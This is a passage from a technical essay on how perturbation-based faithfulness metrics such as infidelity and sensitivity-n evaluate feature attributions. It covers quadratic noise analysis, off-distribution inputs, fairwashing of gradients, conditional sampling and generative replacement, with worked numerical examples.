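| Model and input | Additive removal effects? | Linear under the noise? |
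|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂ at (1, 1) | Yes | No |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), noise up to 1 | No | Yes |
| x₁x₂ + 2x₃ at (1, 1, 1) | No | No |

A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, so it resembles the second row as long as the noise stays within one piece.

### A floor and a distance

Real networks mostly meet neither condition, but infidelity can still rank attributions of them. As the comparison with the least-infidelity attribution φ* showed, an attribution's infidelity is that of φ* plus the mean squared difference between their forecasts. The split works because the errors of φ* are uncorrelated with the perturbations, in the sense that E[I · error] = 0, so expanding the square leaves no cross term. In terms of the scores:

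INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀ E[I Iᵀ] (φ − φ*)

The first term is a lower bound that holds for every attribution. The second is a squared distance between φ and φ*, weighted by how the perturbations move the features together.

For the three-feature model x₁x₂ + 2x₃ with seven equally likely removals, φ* is (0.625, 0.625, 2.125). If v = φ − φ*, the distance is (2/7)[Σvᵢ² + (Σvᵢ)²].

| Attribution | v | Floor | Distance | Infidelity |
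|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 2) | (0.375, 0.375, −0.125) | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.286 |
| B: (0.5, 0.5, 2) | (−0.125, −0.125, −0.125) | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.143 |

Because the errors are summed before squaring, errors in the same direction add up when several features are removed together, and they increase the distance more than errors in opposite directions. Overstating two scores by 0.3 each gives a distance of 0.154, while overstating one and understating the other by 0.3 gives 0.051. If the noise is independent across features with equal variance σ², the distance is the ordinary squared distance times σ².

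Because all attributions share the floor, their ranking for a given input and μ remains valid however nonlinear the model is. The floor does distort the ratios between their infidelities, though. B has half the infidelity of A but only about a quarter of its distance.

Comparing infidelity between inputs is much less safe. In the same three-feature model, the product contributes 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) but 9 at (3, 3, 1), which raises the lowest possible infidelity 81-fold to 7.23. Even the best attribution at (3, 3, 1) therefore scores worse than an attribution of all zeros at (1, 1, 1), which has an infidelity of 4.86. Averaging over the same inputs for every method keeps the comparison between methods fair, but inputs with large output changes can dominate the average.

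Yeh and colleagues' results show the same problem across models. The attribution they fitted to square patches gives a rough estimate of the floor, which is slightly too high because they used a finite sample.

| Square-patch test | Gradient | Fitted attribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.99 | 2.27 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.04 | About 6 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.42 | 0.46 | 5.3 |
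| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.36 | 0.06 | About 6 |

The gradient's infidelity is 64 times higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, but on both datasets it is six or seven times that of the fitted attribution. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the infidelity of both attributions, so the gradient did no better than before relative to the fitted one.

### Very small noise

For a quadratic model, the floor and the distance under Gaussian noise have an exact formula. Let g be the gradient at x and H the curvature matrix, whose entries are the second derivatives of the output. Subtracting I from the input lowers the output by g·I − ½·IᵀHI, so the error of an attribution φ is

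I·(φ − g) + ½·IᵀHI

The average of its square, for noise of standard deviation σ on each feature, is

INFD(φ) = σ²‖φ − g‖² + (σ⁴/4)·(2·tr H² + (tr H)²)

The cross term disappears because it has odd powers of I, which average to zero. tr H is the sum of the curvatures of the individual features, and tr H² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in H. In the three-feature model, H has only two non-zero entries, both 1, for the pair of features that are multiplied together. So tr H = 0 and tr H² = 2, which makes the floor σ⁴. B's distance is 0.5σ².

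The (tr H)² term arises because curvature shifts the average output, and infidelity has no intercept to absorb the shift. In a model with the same curvature in each of 784 pixels and no interactions, this term would account for 99.7% of the floor. The shift would not affect Pearson correlation over the same noise, because correlation subtracts the averages.

As σ shrinks, the floor falls with σ⁴ and the distance only with σ². For B, the two are equal at σ = 0.71, and with much smaller noise the distance accounts for almost all of the infidelity. A test with very small noise therefore only checks whether the attribution equals the gradient. This holds approximately for any smooth model, because such a model is close to quadratic in a small enough neighbourhood.

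That check is uninformative when the output has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and hardly responds to small changes. Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output there is 0.993 above its value at the baseline of 0, but the slope is only 0.034. With σ = 0.02, the standard deviation used in *FRInGe*, three possible scores compare as follows:

| Score | Infidelity under noise, σ = 0.02 | Squared error for removing the feature |
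|---|---|---|
| 0.034, the gradient | 0.000000003 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 |
| 0.993, integrated gradients | 0.00037 | 0 |

On the noise test, a score of zero does about 800 times better than the score that exactly predicts the effect of removing the feature. Both columns are correct for their own perturbations, because the noise test measures the feature's slope and the removal test measures its contribution. But the noise column would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses the feature at all.

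Tiny ripples in the output cause the opposite error. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1, but its gradient at 0 is 11. When the noise is much smaller than the width of a ripple, a score of 11 has the lowest infidelity. At σ = 0.2, a score of 11 has an infidelity of about 4 and a score of 1 has an infidelity of 0.00005. The noise scale should therefore be about the size of the input changes the user cares about.

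Yeh and colleagues give a more general bound for the gradient. If L is the greatest curvature in any direction within reach of the perturbations, then

INFD(gradient) ≤ (L²/2) · E‖I‖⁴

The paper's own derivation justifies a factor of L²/4, which halves the bound. With Gaussian noise on d features, E‖I‖⁴ is σ⁴·d(d + 2), and the tighter bound is exact for a quadratic model that curves equally in every direction. On the three-feature model, it gives 3.75σ⁴, while the true value is σ⁴. Low curvature guarantees a good score for the gradient, but the gradient can also score well when curvature is high.

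They use the bound to argue for adversarial training. They prove that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on the gradient's size and the curvature, and infer that reducing the adversarial loss smooths the model. This doesn't follow, because the loss can fall while its upper limit stays the same.

### Bad content or the wrong form

A high infidelity can thus mean that the scores are wrong, or that no list of scores could be right. Critics of these tests can fairly object that in the second case the fault is in the form of the explanation, and the scores themselves should not be counted as wrong. Occlusion, for example, is meant to measure only the effect of removing each feature by itself, and it does so in every model.

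Two models from Kumar and colleagues make the difference clear:

f₁(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

f₂(x) = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃

The features are independent with a mean of 0. At (1, 1, 1), both outputs are 3 and both sets of Shapley values are (1, 1, 1). With a baseline of zero and seven equally likely removals, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 for f₁ and 0.571 for f₂. No attribution for f₂ can have an infidelity below 0.357, which is nearly two-thirds of 0.571.

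Kumar and colleagues measure the missing part separately for each feature. They arrange the sets of features as the corners of a cube, where each edge adds one feature to a set, and label each edge with the resulting output change. For feature i, they keep the labels on the edges that add i and set all the others to zero. They find the function on the corners whose changes along the edges are closest to these labels. The function's value at the full set is the Shapley value of feature i, and the differences between the labels and the function's changes are the Shapley residual.

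For f₂, the residual is zero for feature 1 and non-zero for features 2 and 3. The residual for the pair {2, 3} is zero, which shows that the two interact only with each other. All residuals are zero exactly when the features' effects are additive. If the tester always removes features the same way, additivity is also the condition for some attribution to satisfy sensitivity-n at every n.

Another of their examples shows why the objection shouldn't excuse every bad score. An admissions rule depends on the applicant's gender g and department d, each coded as 1 or −1 with a mean of 0:

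f(g, d) = g + d − 2·g·d

For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, the output is 0 and both Shapley values are 0. These values satisfy completeness, but a reader would conclude from them that gender had no effect, even though removing either factor alone raises the output by 1. Over the three possible removals, the infidelity of (0, 0) is 0.667, and the lowest infidelity any attribution can reach is 0.444. Much of the error therefore comes from the additive form, but the error is still a useful warning because that form obscures what may be discrimination.

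### Reporting the floor

One reply to the objection is to publish the floor alongside the infidelity, to show how much of the error a better attribution could remove. Dividing both by E[change²], the mean squared output change, makes them easier to compare across inputs. For the three-feature model, the best attribution accounts for 98.2% of the squared change at (1, 1, 1) and 91.7% at (3, 3, 1).

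To estimate the floor, the evaluator has to measure the regression's error on new perturbations, because a regression with at least as many scores as perturbations can usually fit its sample perfectly. When Yeh and colleagues fitted their attribution on ImageNet, they grouped the pixels into two-by-two blocks to save memory. The resulting floor applies to attributions of blocks rather than individual pixels.

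A high percentage doesn't rule out large errors on particular sets either. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) consider a product of d features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zero. Removing one or more features lowers the output from 1 to 0. They add up an attribution's absolute errors over all possible sets of features, compute the lowest total any attribution can achieve for d from 2 to 20, and conjecture that this minimum grows exponentially with d.

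The growth is real but comes from the number of sets. For an even number of features, the lowest total is exactly C(d, d/2) − 1, which an attribution of 2/d for every feature achieves. Dividing by the number of sets gives an average that falls:

| Features | Sets | Lowest total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.245 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.176 |

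The average improves because most sets contain about half of the features, and half of the scores add up to 1. The same attribution predicts a drop of 0.1 for a single feature out of 20, when the true drop is 1, and it predicts a drop of 2 for all 20. A test that draws every set with equal probability would rarely reveal either error.

You et al. find a similar pattern when features are added to a zero baseline instead of removed. Their model is a sum of two products that share a third of the features. With 18 features, an attribution that gives every feature zero has a total error of 128 across the 262,144 possible feature sets, or 0.0005 per set. Its predictions are nearly always right because the output stays at zero until every feature in one of the products has been added. They call the features in such products "correlated", but the difficulty comes from how the model combines the features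 and would remain if they were statistically independent.

### Adding interaction terms

The other reply is to let the explanation describe interactions. In the three-feature model, removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 1 less than attribution A predicts, so adding a single correction of −1 for that pair makes all seven forecasts exact. The same correction, multiplied by I₁I₂, also makes the forecast exact under any noise.

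You and colleagues use scores for groups of features. The whole score of a group is lost as soon as any of its members is removed. For the three-feature model, a score of 1 for {1, 2} and a score of 2 for {3} predict every removal:

| Explanation | Scores | Infidelity | Share of squared change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 3 | 0.286 | 94.1% |
| Attribution B | 3 | 0.143 | 97.1% |
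| Best attribution | 3 | 0.089 | 98.2% |
| Groups {1, 2} and {3} | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Shapley–Taylor indices, an extension of Shapley values that Kumar and colleagues compare with their residuals, give the same explanation. They assign scores to sets of features up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, the only non-zero scores here are 2 for feature 3 and 1 for the pair {1, 2}.

You et al. prove that if the terms of a polynomial involve m different groups of features, m group scores are enough for zero error with a baseline of zero. The theorem guarantees a short explanation only when m is small, and a deep network may need very many groups. More terms also make it easier to fit a sample by chance, so comparing an attribution with an interaction explanation requires counting the terms in each and testing both on perturbations that were not used to fit them.

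You and colleagues' practical method builds a new predictor from the original network instead of explaining the network's full response. For each input, it learns up to 20 groups, each containing the 20% of image patches or words with the highest learned scores. The original network makes a prediction from each group alone, and the new predictor outputs a weighted sum of these predictions. Because the predictor is built this way, the group contributions add up exactly to its output, which can differ from the original network's.

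Using too few groups can raise the error rate. Keeping only the 20% of patches that LIME ranked highest, as a single group, gave an error rate of 33% on ImageNet-S photographs, compared with 10% for the original network. The paper reports that its learned groups outperformed earlier networks of this kind on image and text tasks.

### What an attribution implies about other inputs

An attribution that perfectly predicts the effects of one set of perturbations may still reveal little about the model's behavior on other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this problem for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume the user knows which class of functions the model belongs to and has seen its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that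 the user could not already rule out.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if their slopes are limited in size. Changing a function only in a tiny neighbourhood of x can give it any permitted gradient at x without affecting its values at any finite sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Yeh and colleagues' bound uses the same kind of limit on curvature to show that the gradient has low infidelity.

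Additivity doesn't give the same protection. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values are uninformative for sums of one-feature decision trees of unlimited depth, even though these values recover each feature's contribution exactly in such models. A deep tree can change its output on an arbitrarily narrow interval, so knowing a feature's contribution at one value reveals nothing certain about its contribution at nearby values. An attribution can therefore satisfy sensitivity-n for every n and still leave the model's response to a slightly different input completely open. Adding any finite number of further explanations doesn't change this. Shapley values are informative when the depth of the trees is limited.

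Publishing the infidelity would add information, but none that counts under this definition, because infidelity is an average and a deep tree can change its output around any finite sample of points while leaving an average almost unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for "anchors", which are rules that give the model's decision over a region of inputs, when the rule holds in only part of the region.

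Their definition requires certainty, but most users would settle for a high probability. An infidelity of v guarantees that at most v/t² of the draws from μ have an error larger than t. Attribution A has an infidelity of 0.0016 under noise with σ = 0.2, so its forecast is wrong by more than 0.2 in at most 4% of draws. This guarantee covers only perturbations drawn from μ, so its value depends on whether μ produces the inputs the user will meet. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

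## Whether random perturbation escapes the off-distribution objection

Most choices of μ produce inputs that don't occur outside a test, such as photographs with grey pixels scattered across them or reviews with a third of the words missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) states the standard objection to using such inputs in tests. When the output falls after a test removes some features, the cause may be the loss of those features or the strangeness of the altered input, and the test can't distinguish these causes.

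Hooker and colleagues tested random masks, so their evidence bears directly on sensitivity-n and infidelity. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network couldn't use it because it had not been trained on such images.

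Ninety per cent is more than most random tests remove. Ancona and colleagues stopped at about 80% of the features, and Kavak and Wachinger removed only 5% in their faithfulness correlation. But removing fewer features causes problems too. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) from a text and varied only what replaced them. Since the same tokens were missing each time, any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. On sentences from film reviews, the language model BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with all-zero embeddings than with its own mask token. Ancona and colleagues used all-zero embeddings in their text experiments.

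### What a fixed μ repairs

Another fault of ranked deletion is that it scores each attribution method on different inputs, because the attribution decides which features to remove. A compact heat map removes one region of a photograph, while a scattered map removes pixels all over it, and one kind of damage may disrupt the network's prediction more than the other. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, suspect that this explains why three common deletion tests all ranked SmoothGrad, which produces scattered maps, first on convolutional networks. They show examples where even random scattered masks change the prediction while most of the picture is still visible.

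The shape of the hole can also give away the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network that has trained on such images can read the class from the hole, which makes the good attribution look bad. Rong and colleagues divide the information about the class into three terms:

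information in the masked image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − information the mask would add to the masked image

If the filler is easy to recognise, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the mask's own information counts in full. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still supplements its deletion tests with one that Rong and colleagues designed to limit this leak.

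Using a μ that doesn't depend on the attribution removes the fault. Every method is then tested on the same draws, and a mask drawn without regard to the image contains no information about the class. In the terms of Shanklin and colleagues, the explanation then affects only the assessment, not the comparisons. The prediction gap tests and soft token masking don't meet this condition, because their draws depend on the attribution.

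Some critics apply the off-distribution objection to both random-perturbation tests and ranked deletion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises it against sensitivity-n and ranked deletion in the same sentence. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, likewise groups the random-removal tests of Bhatt and Yeh with ranked deletion. They are right that random tests use off-distribution inputs, but these tests at least use the same inputs for every attribution method.

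### Why the shared error doesn't cancel

The strangeness of the perturbed inputs can change how infidelity ranks attribution methods. Infidelity splits into a floor, which is the same for every attribution, and a distance from each attribution to the least-infidelity attribution φ*, so the ranking depends on the distance. The regression that produces φ* uses the model's outputs on the perturbed inputs, so if those outputs are artefacts, φ* reflects the artefacts too.

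A model of two features that are always equal in the data shows the effect:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 3(x₁ − x₂)²

On real data the squared term is zero, so the output equals the common value of the two features. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and (0.5, 0.5) is the sensible attribution. Suppose μ removes feature 1, feature 2 or both with equal probability, using a baseline of zero. Removing both lowers the output by 1. Removing only one produces an input such as (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, and raises the output from 1 to 3.5.

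The attribution (−0.5, −0.5) has the lowest infidelity, 4, while (0.5, 0.5) scores 6. Under the best-scoring attribution, both features lower the output, although the output rises with them on every real input.

In general, suppose that a part e of each observed change comes from strangeness. It alters the gap between the infidelities of two attributions φ and ψ by

−2 · E[(I·φ − I·ψ) · e]

This is zero only if the error is uncorrelated with the difference between the two forecasts. In the example, e is −3 for each single removal and 0 for the double one. The forecasts of (0.5, 0.5) exceed those of (−0.5, −0.5) by 1, 1 and 2, so the average product of e and this difference is −2, and the gap shifts by 4. Without the squared term, (0.5, 0.5) would have an infidelity of 0 and (−0.5, −0.5) would have an infidelity of 2.

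If masking itself lowers the output by the same amount for every masked input, faithfulness correlation stays the same, whereas infidelity counts that loss as error in the scores. Neither metric can remove an error that varies with the set of features masked.

### Small noise

Iselborn and colleagues and *FRInGe* add a little noise instead of removing features, which keeps the input close to the data. For this model, doing so also restores the sensible order. With σ = 0.1 on each feature, (0.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0.0108, lower than the 0.0308 of (−0.5, −0.5). The squared term is flat where the features are equal, so small perturbations barely change it.

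This escape depends on that flatness. Replacing 3(x₁ − x₂)² with 3(x₁ − x₂) gives a model with the same output on all real data. The new model simplifies to the linear function 3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂, so the attribution (3.5, −2.5) has zero infidelity at every noise level and for every removal.

| Model and test | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared term, removals | 6 | 4 | 12 |
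| Squared term, noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.0108 | 0.0308 | 0.1908 |
| Linear term, removals | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Linear term, noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |

Reducing σ to 0.01 would divide the first two scores in the last row by 100 without changing the order. A test with very small noise mostly checks whether an attribution equals the gradient, so it also checks slopes in directions in which the data never varies. The 3 in the linear term is also arbitrary, because changing it to −3 would make the perfect attribution (−2.5, 3.5) without changing the model's output on any real input.

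High-dimensional data makes this worse. When noise has the same average size in every direction, the share of its average squared length that lies in the directions in which the data varies equals the number of those directions divided by the number of features. If photographs with 150,528 colour values varied in only 1,000 independent directions, that share would be under 1%.

### Choosing the gradient

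A dishonest developer could exploit this freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier and any target gradient, there is another classifier that gives the same output on all the data but has a gradient close to the target. The proof assumes that the data lies on a smooth d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside a D-dimensional space. Training determines only the slopes along this surface. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the new gradient and the target is at most d/D.

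Their credit example works like the model with two equal features. A bank's logistic regression has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so it discriminates heavily, and its gradient says so. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Taxes are always 40% of income in the data, so the quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the logit without changing a single decision:

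| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features, although those features together still contribute only 0.1 × income for any real applicant. Infidelity can't detect the manipulation because the manipulated logit is linear, so its gradient predicts every noisy change exactly and gets a perfect score of 0.

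Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data can vary. Here, the projection turns the manipulated weights into about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender dominates again. For the two equal features, it turns (3.5, −2.5) into (0.5, 0.5). But it also turns (1, 0), the gradient of a model that uses only feature 1, into (0.5, 0.5), so it hides which feature the model uses. Other applications also require estimating the directions from the data first.

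### "The model does behave this way"

Defenders of perturbation tests can reply that none of these outputs is an error. The first model does output 3.5 at (0, 1), and the bank's second model does respond strongly to taxes when income stays fixed. An explanation that left out this behavior would describe a different model. Hase and colleagues, who reject the use of off-distribution inputs, accept part of this reply. They write that for a single trained model "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence." The tester replaced the features, and this changed the output.

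The reply also weakens one of Hooker and colleagues' demonstrations. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of deletion without retraining, since the deleted features were uninformative. But all the features shared a common source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 to cancel that noise in the other four. The test therefore correctly showed that the model depended on the 12 features, and was wrong only as a measure of which features carried information about the label.

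The defence is strongest when people need to know how a model behaves on strange inputs, which an attacker may submit or a broken sensor may produce. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature at all also needs to vary that feature alone, even if it never varies alone in practice.

Most users, however, ask about realistic inputs. A rejected applicant wants to know how the decision would differ for another possible applicant, not an impossible one, such as someone who earns a normal income but pays no tax under a fixed tax rate. Hase and colleagues add that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Off-distribution outputs also depend on the network's random initial weights and on other choices that no one meant to explain.

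They illustrate this with a version of BERT that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A test that replaces the word with the mask token compares every prediction with the output for the mask token alone. That token never appeared in the training data, so its output is largely arbitrary. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a probability of 0.9 of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.95. The correct score for "good" is then 0.4 in the first run and −0.05 in the second, even if the two models agree on every real word.

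Both sides can be right because they ask different questions. A test that supports claims about possible applicants needs a μ that produces possible applicants. Hase and colleagues would instead train the model itself on randomly masked inputs, while *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on random masks and tests explanations on the copy.

### Weighting by closeness to the data

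A tester can also give off-distribution inputs less weight instead of changing the draws. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, tried this on a ranked-deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, most important first. A lower area is better. They trained a separate network to measure how closely an image resembles its nearest class, and rescaled the result so that the original image gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. Their weighted score multiplies the class probability by this closeness.

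They compared two explanation methods, sliding-patch occlusion and RISE, with modified versions that use the same closeness weights. RISE shows the classifier many randomly masked copies of an image and adds up the masks, each weighted by the resulting class probability. They used groups of 500 images from ImageNet and from VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes. In each cell, the original method comes first and the modified version second.

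| Method, images and classifier | Ordinary deletion | Weighted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 / 0.113 | 0.075 / 0.070 |
| RISE, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.113 / 0.112 | 0.073 / 0.069 |
| RISE, VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 / 0.212 | 0.120 / 0.083 |
| RISE, VOC, VGG-16 | 0.106 / 0.136 | 0.072 / 0.059 |
| Occlusion, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.179 / 0.152 | 0.111 / 0.084 |
| Occlusion, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.125 / 0.134 | 0.080 / 0.075 |
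| Occlusion, VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.183 / 0.251 | 0.113 / 0.104 |
| Occlusion, VOC, VGG-16 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.348 / 0.346 |

Ordinary deletion favours the original method in five of the eight rows, and weighted deletion favours the modified version in all eight. (The last row can't be right if both columns cover the same images, because the weights never exceed 1 and so can't raise a score.) Which method scores better on deletion therefore depends heavily on how the tester treats strange inputs.

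The experiment doesn't show that the weighted verdicts are better, because the modified methods use the same weights as the metric that favours them. Modified occlusion did worse on VOC in a separate check of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, at 81% compared with 86% for one classifier and 84% compared with 88% for the other. But 39 participants in a user study preferred the modified maps.

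Multiplying the class probability by closeness also creates a problem, because a very strange image then counts as if the classifier had lost all confidence in the class, which is the best possible result for a deletion test. A method can thus improve its weighted score by making the image unrecognisable sooner. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) includes an optional step with the same structure, which multiplies the output on one of the two inputs it compares by a weight based on uncertainty.

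For infidelity, it makes more sense to weight the whole squared error, which amounts to choosing a different μ. In the model with the squared term, if each single removal gets a tenth of the weight of the double removal, the infidelity of (0.5, 0.5) is 1.5 and that of (−0.5, −0.5) is 4. The sensible attribution, (0.5, 0.5), has the lower infidelity whenever each single removal gets less than 0.4 times the weight of the double removal. But on the linear model, (3.5, −2.5) still scores 0 under any weighting, because its forecasts are always exact.

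Measuring closeness also requires training another model, which took Qiu and colleagues 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet on four GPUs. If that model measures closeness poorly, the weights will be poor too.

### Conditional sampling

A tester can also draw replacements for the missing features from their conditional distribution, which is their distribution in the data when the remaining features have their observed values. If the two equal features move together with σ = 0.1, then for both models the attribution (0.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0 and (−0.5, −0.5) has an infidelity of 0.04. All the perturbed inputs are realistic, and the artefacts no longer appear.

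But as with the three-feature model, the test can no longer distinguish between some attributions. Here any other pair of scores that sums to 1, such as (3.5, −2.5) or (1, 0), also gets a perfect 0.

Conditional removal does favour an even division, but for a questionable reason. Removing feature 1 alone changes nothing, because its value can be inferred from feature 2. If the data has a mean of zero and the test averages the output over the replacements, the drops for removing feature 1, feature 2 and both are 0, 0 and 1. These drops are the same for every model with the same output on the data, including one that doesn't use feature 2. The conditional Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for all of these models, so an auditor could see a score of 0.5 for a feature that the model never uses. The two single-feature drops also don't sum to the drop for removing both, so even the best attribution,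 (1/3, 1/3), has an infidelity of 0.111.

Whether this is a fault depends on the question. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), conditional sampling is right for finding which features carry information about the prediction in data like the training data. In that case, the strange inputs that independent sampling creates are "a genuine cost rather than a modeling convenience". Someone who wants to know the effect of intervening on a feature needs independent sampling. An auditor could also run both tests. On the linear model, (0.5, 0.5) scores 0 when the features move together and 0.18 when they move separately, and that gap would alert the auditor to a trick like the bank's.

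Conditional distributions are also hard to obtain. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that they are usually unknown, so users must approximate one for each set of features they remove. Twenty features form over a million sets, but a test that draws 100 random sets needs at most 100 approximations per input.

*shapr* (2025) describes a software package that estimates conditional Shapley values in two ways. The first generates samples from an estimated conditional distribution, and its accuracy depends on how well those samples follow the true distribution. The second trains a regression to predict the model's output from the remaining features, and its accuracy depends on how flexible the regression is and how well it is trained. Either way, errors in the estimated distribution or the regression become errors in the output change that the test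 treats as correct. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds that neither shapr nor a second package, xplainfi, provides confidence intervals with established coverage for the conditional importances it returns.

So far there is little evidence that conditional explanations help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, found that the conditional version significantly increased analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy. The audit did not test metrics, but a metric with a conditional μ would tend to favour explanations of this kind.

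### Generated replacements

For images and text, a generative model can fill in the removed parts with plausible content, which approximates conditional sampling. Sarpong and Commey call this the principled fix and point out that the generative model needs validating too. Qiu and colleagues doubt that an image that looks natural to people is necessarily in-distribution for the classifier.

The text experiment by Hase and colleagues gives some support to that doubt. One of their five fillers averaged the classifier's predictions over replacement words from a language model. Accuracy with this filler was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best one, and it took too much computation for them to use in training. They read lower accuracy as a sign of stranger inputs, but it could also come from a change in meaning. A fluent replacement for a missing adjective can turn a bad review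 into a good one, and the classifier is then marked wrong even though it classified the new sentence correctly. A mask token shows that a word is missing without adding new evidence.

Cohen and colleagues use this ability to change the meaning on purpose. Their test divides the photograph into patches and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the most relevant 10% to 50% of them as the class that the classifier ranked second. The attribution does well if the classifier switches to that class. A switch to an unrelated class, which often happens with grey or blurred pixels, doesn't count.

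They measured how far each test separates real attribution methods from a random map, on a scale where the best and worst methods are 1 apart:

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, repainting patches did about as well as blurring them or filling them with the average colour. The results suggest that realistic replacements reduce the noise in a test, at least for convolutional networks. But a wide separation doesn't prove that the test ranks the real methods correctly. The attribution also still determines which patches are repainted, so the test grades each method on different images. Repainting random patches would avoid that.

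Repainting also limits what a tester can study. Based on classifications by ResNet-50 and VGG, the generator could reliably draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the test excludes images whose second-ranked class is one of the other 339. The generator is also slow and handles patches much better than scattered pixels. Cai and colleagues object that generative replacement gives up precise control over what the tester changes. A generator may add a new object or alter the lighting, whereas with grey pixels the tester knows exactly what replaced the original.

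The newest evidence on realistic inputs comes from explanation methods. Some recent versions of integrated gradients replace the straight line from the baseline with a curved path from a generative model, so that the images along the way look more natural. Kavak and Wachinger straightened these paths while keeping the same endpoints, and the attributions did as well or better. Starting from random noise, with no generator, also matched or beat the generative versions. But their perturbation tests replace pixels with the average colour, which is itself off-distribution, so an explanation could be more accurate about realistic changes without scoring any better.

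## Whether the scores are reliable and agree

The scores can be unreliable even after a tester has chosen a perturbation distribution. Repeating the test should give the same ranking of attribution methods, other faithfulness tests should mostly agree, and a correct attribution should score better than a wrong one. The last is the hardest to check because nobody knows the correct attribution for most networks.

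### Sampling noise

Infidelity is an average over μ, estimated from a limited number of random draws. The typical error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model. On the three-feature model f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃, with all seven removals equally likely, attribution B, (0.5, 0.5, 2), has half the infidelity of attribution A, (1, 1, 2). A test with 20 draws would still give A the lower estimate about 11% of the time, but a test with 640 draws would almost never do so.

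Iselborn and colleagues used skin-lesion images to measure how much infidelity varies between batches of perturbations. They ran a network on 640 perturbations, repeatedly drew batches of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 from that pool, and computed infidelity for each batch. By the square-root rule, the spread between batches should fall by a factor of 5.7 from the smallest size to the largest. But all the attribution methods had infidelities between about 0.0004 and 0.0008, and their error ranges overlapped heavily. The true spread is also wider than the measured one, because large batches from a single pool share many perturbations.

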